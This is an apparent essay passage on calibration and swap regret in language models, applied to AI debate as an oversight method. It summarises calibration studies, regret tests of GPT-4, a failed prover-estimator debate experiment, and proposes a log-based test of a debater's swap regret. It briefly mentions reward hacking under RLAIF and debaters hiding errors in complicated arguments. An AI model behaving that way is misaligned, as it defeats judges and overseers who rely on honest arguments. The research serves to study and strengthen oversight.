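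A predictor is *locally loss-optimal* for a set of rules if none of them lowers its loss. It can still be a poor predictor, because the rules use only its output. The property concerns one fixed distribution of questions, whereas a regret guarantee covers every possible sequence.

A neural network can't easily apply an adjustment that changes abruptly, so Błasiok and colleagues also study smooth adjustments. They prove that if a predictor has a smooth calibration error of $s$, a smooth adjustment can lower its squared error by at least $s^2$. For example, a predictor that always gives a 70% chance to an event that happens 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and changing its prediction to 60% would lower its squared error by exactly 0.01.

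Training on a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose half of the examples have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to these data and ends up badly calibrated, because it can't represent the function that would correct its output. A deep network could represent that function with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network will already include such easy improvements.

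### Calibration by meaning

To measure calibration on free text, we must decide which answers count as the same, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question and use a second language model to group them by meaning, except for some mathematics answers, where text matching is enough. The tested model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group. It is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

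The corresponding adjustment multiplies the probability of every text in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ may depend only on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Consider the questions with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which the largest group is right. The adjustment changes the average cross-entropy by

$$\ln\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\bigr)-a\tau .$$

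This expression is convex and its slope at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$, so $\tau=0$ is the best choice exactly when $c=a$. With confidence $c=0.7$ and accuracy $a=0.6$, the best choice is $\tau\approx-0.44$, which lowers the loss by about 0.023 per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence for any way of grouping texts.

The paper has only partial proofs that training finds these adjustments. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it must start adjusting at the first token. It can do this easily only if it can tell, before writing anything, how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer. The paper therefore predicts good calibration in *base* models, which have had only pretraining, when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after training on rewards, or when a model reasons step by step and doesn't know in advance which answer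 it will reach.

They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The evaluations used two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

| Model | Answer style | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A phrase or a sentence | Nearly always well calibrated, at every size |
| Tuned to follow instructions | A phrase or a sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
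| Base | Step by step, mathematics | Underconfident |
| Tuned to follow instructions | Step by step, mathematics | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

The underconfidence arose because the most common final answer to school problems was almost always right but often appeared in only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by comparing a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version further trained on preferences between answers. The first two, which had learned only from a proper loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated.

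### Why a judge's reward can undo calibration

Suppose that a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but that the first is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives the first answer with probability 0.7. Now reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Policy | Average reward | Swap regret | Confidence | Accuracy of the likelier answer |
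|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.12 | 70% | 70% |
| First answer always | 0.70 | 0 | 100% | 70% |

The calibrated policy has swap regret under this reward, because replacing the second answer with the first gains 0.4 in 30% of rounds. The policy without swap regret under this reward is overconfident. Each policy has no swap regret under some objective, but the objectives differ. So the good calibration of base models isn't evidence that a debater trained on verdicts has low swap regret, nor is poor calibration after such training evidence of high swap regret.

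Developers can add a proper loss to the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the usual reward for correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses the meanings of answers instead of stated probabilities. It rewards a correct answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, and an incorrect answer for disagreeing with them.

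Results differ on whether calibration reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) compares two methods of this kind with plain GRPO on competition mathematics problems. Both greatly reduced calibration error but noticeably lowered accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that GRPO harms calibration because it computes each update from rewards alone, and reports both high accuracy and good calibration with a method that also uses the model's uncertainty. The tests were again mostly in mathematics, where a program can check answers more reliably than a judge can decide a debate.

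### Regret in repeated decisions

Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured external regret directly. In each round, a language model received the losses of all actions in earlier rounds and chose a probability for each action in the next round. The prompt included an instruction to use the history but didn't mention regret. The main tests had two actions, losses between 0 and 10, and 25 rounds.

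The researchers fitted total regret to a power of the number of rounds, $t^b$. If $b$ is below 1, average regret falls over time.

| Losses | $b$ for GPT-4 | $b$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Linear trend | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Periodic | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With two actions, swap regret is at most twice external regret, so GPT-4's swap regret in these tests must have been modest too. This bound doesn't hold for three or more actions.

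GPT-4 failed on two other sequences. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, and the losses were noisy. GPT-4 had easily spotted the pattern without noise, but with it $b$ was 1.96. In the other, whichever action GPT-4 favoured had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of 0. A learner can keep its regret low here only by choosing both actions with nearly equal probability. GPT-4 didn't, and $b$ was 1.13. GPT-4 Turbo did about as badly on both sequences. A debater's opponent could behave like this second environment by preparing replies to whatever the debater argues most.

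The form of the history also mattered. On one test sequence of 500 rounds, GPT-4 had lower regret than standard algorithms when given every past round, but much higher regret when given only each action's total loss. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that low swap regret requires more information than these totals.

Park and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the successes. Suppose the training text contains noisy records of some situation, followed by the action that was really best. Under strong assumptions about the noise, a model that predicts such text well will behave like Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. They fitted a model of this type to GPT-4's choices, and its regret was close to GPT-4's. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data.

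Their remedy is to train the network on its regret. The training procedure draws random loss sequences, runs the network on each, computes its regret and adjusts the weights to reduce that regret. The procedure can give more weight to the sequences with the highest regret. No one has to label the best action. On the two sequences on which GPT-4 failed, a small Transformer trained this way had values of $b$ of 0.55 and 0.03. But a separate test for a downward trend in average regret was inconclusive in both cases, with $p$-values of 0.27 and 0.08.

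### Training on swap regret

Park and Ozdaglar replaced external regret with swap regret in this training loss. Their theorem shows only that training could stop at Blum and Mansour's algorithm, so they also trained networks with one layer of attention from random starting weights. Two of these networks played 20 rounds of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others.

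The table shows how much a player could have gained per round. The last entry for uniform play is calculated from the game's payoffs, in which only one of the three actions is worth replacing.

| Learner | Gain from the best single replacement | Gain from the best swap function |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Blum and Mansour's algorithm | 0.062 | not reported |
| Trained network, rescaled | 0.063 | 0.096 |
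| Trained network, not rescaled | 0.097 | 0.163 |

The rescaling multiplies the learned weights by the number of actions, because the inputs are smaller in play than in training. With this rescaling, the network nearly matches Blum and Mansour's algorithm on single replacements. On full swap regret, it is only 14% better than choosing at random, and without the rescaling it is worse than random. The run lasted only twenty rounds, so these results are weak evidence about the long-run guarantee. However, they show that a network can learn something close to a no-swap-regret algorithm for three actions.

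*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation from the University of Warwick, studies whether networks learn to use private signals. In its two-action coordination games, a mediator privately recommends an action to each of two networks. Networks trained on ordinary regret ignored the recommendations. Changing the architecture left the success rate at 0%, but a curriculum that began with games where obedience had especially high payoffs raised it to 43%. Networks trained on "obedience regret", the gain from disobeying a recommendation, succeeded in 79% of unseen games on average.

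Sampat describes this obedience regret as swap regret, but the two differ. Two players who ignore their signals and always play the same Nash equilibrium have no swap regret, but they can still have obedience regret because the mediator may recommend something else. So the networks learned to use the signals because the objective favoured obedience, which low swap regret doesn't require. The loss as printed is also flawed because it depends on the opponent's strategy but not the learner's. The learner therefore can't reduce it by changing its own strategy. The recorded loss was zero from the first checkpoint on, even though about a fifth of the unseen games still failed.

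*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses swap regret to train agents in games whose state changes over time. Replacing whole sequences of moves would be too complex, so the method approximates swap regret by the gain from switching actions in the current state. In a debate, this would mean changing one turn at a time.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a measurement of swap regret in a frontier language model. The nearest recent work is about Nash equilibrium instead. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that off-the-shelf reasoning models come close to this equilibrium in repeated games. The proof assumes that the models learn to predict their opponents and respond well to those predictions, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

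Even an exact Nash equilibrium of a repeated game can have high swap regret. Suppose two players cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma because each would punish a defection. If cooperation earns 0.6 and defecting against a cooperator earns 1, each player has a swap regret of 0.4. Swap regret holds the opponent's past moves fixed, so it leaves out the punishment that a defection would have triggered.

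### Training models in a prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in Brown-Cohen and Irving's debate protocol, and describe this as its first complete test. They used questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set from the GPT-3.5 debate experiment. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover repeatedly split a claim into subclaims and pursued the one where it estimated that the estimator's probability was most wrong. When a subclaim was simple enough, a stronger language model judged it several times, and the majority vote decided the result.

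Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score. The prover trained after every fifth batch, with a reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. A run had up to 100 batches, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest run took four days to complete 120 batches. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5.

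Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably lead to behaviour that gradient training can learn. They also say in the abstract that the players converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements don't support this, because a prover that stays almost identical to its starting model hasn't converged to a new strategy. They call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, yet they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the limitations. They also didn't measure whether provers hid errors in complicated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

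The experiment is better evidence of a practical obstacle. The prover can learn to expose errors only if it can write sensible subclaims and the checker's verdicts are reliable. Here the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou propose fixing these problems one at a time, starting with an estimator trained in advance and subclaims that a program can check.

Competition between debaters may be another obstacle. Lechner and colleagues show that treating debaters as opponents can lead to worse learning than letting them cooperate. Other recent work is more favourable to debate, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). But we can't infer a debater's swap regret from better judgments or less reward hacking, because swap regret depends on the reward the debater's other arguments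 would have earned.

### A test that could be run now

A developer could estimate part of a debater's swap regret from a log of its debates. The idea is to find the replacement rule that would have helped most in one half of the log, and then see whether it also helps in the other half. With ten classes of arguments, the test could go like this:

1. Define the classes before looking at any rewards. They could include "affirm the claim with a quotation" and "deny the claim without evidence".
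2. Let the debater argue 2,000 questions, choosing its own side, and record its arguments and the judge's rewards. A separate model assigns each argument to a class.
3. Split the questions into two halves, with all questions about the same document in the same half.
4. In the first half, have the debater write an argument from each of the other nine classes for every question. Run a new debate for each one, because the opponent would have replied differently.
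5. For each class that the debater chose, find the replacement class with the highest average reward.
6. Apply these replacements in the second half, run the new debates and measure the average gain.

The second half is necessary because some replacements will look good in the first half by chance. Suppose every argument wins half the time, whatever its class, and the debater used each class 100 times in the first half. The best-looking replacements would still appear to gain about 0.08 per question there, but their expected gain in the second half would be zero.

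A rule that depends only on the class would miss errors that depend on the question. To catch these, the developer could train a small model on the first half to predict, from the question and the debater's argument, which replacement would earn the most. The developer would then test the model's choices on the second half in the same way.

On questions with known answers, the developer should also test the rule of replacing every false argument with a true one, which needs no fitting. Suppose the debater argued falsely on 20% of the questions, and this rule would have raised its average reward by 0.01. The judge margin on the falsehoods this debater actually chose is then 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The bound $\varepsilon/\gamma$ requires this margin, which a random sample of falsehoods might not reveal. A negative margin would mean the judge preferred the debater's falsehoods to the true replacements.

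The number of questions limits how small a gain the test can detect. If each verdict is 0 or 1 and close to a coin toss, 1,000 questions in the second half give a margin of error of about 0.04. That is small enough to detect the swap regret of 0.35 in the example with easy and hard questions. Measuring a gain to within 0.001 would take about 2 million questions, which is possible with an automated judge but not with people.

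A clear gain in the second half would show that the debater has at least about that much regret against the rules in the test. A gain near zero would be weaker evidence that its regret is low, because finer classes or a better way of choosing replacements might still reveal a rule that produces a gain. Either result would apply only to the judge, opponent and kinds of questions tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever one of these changed.
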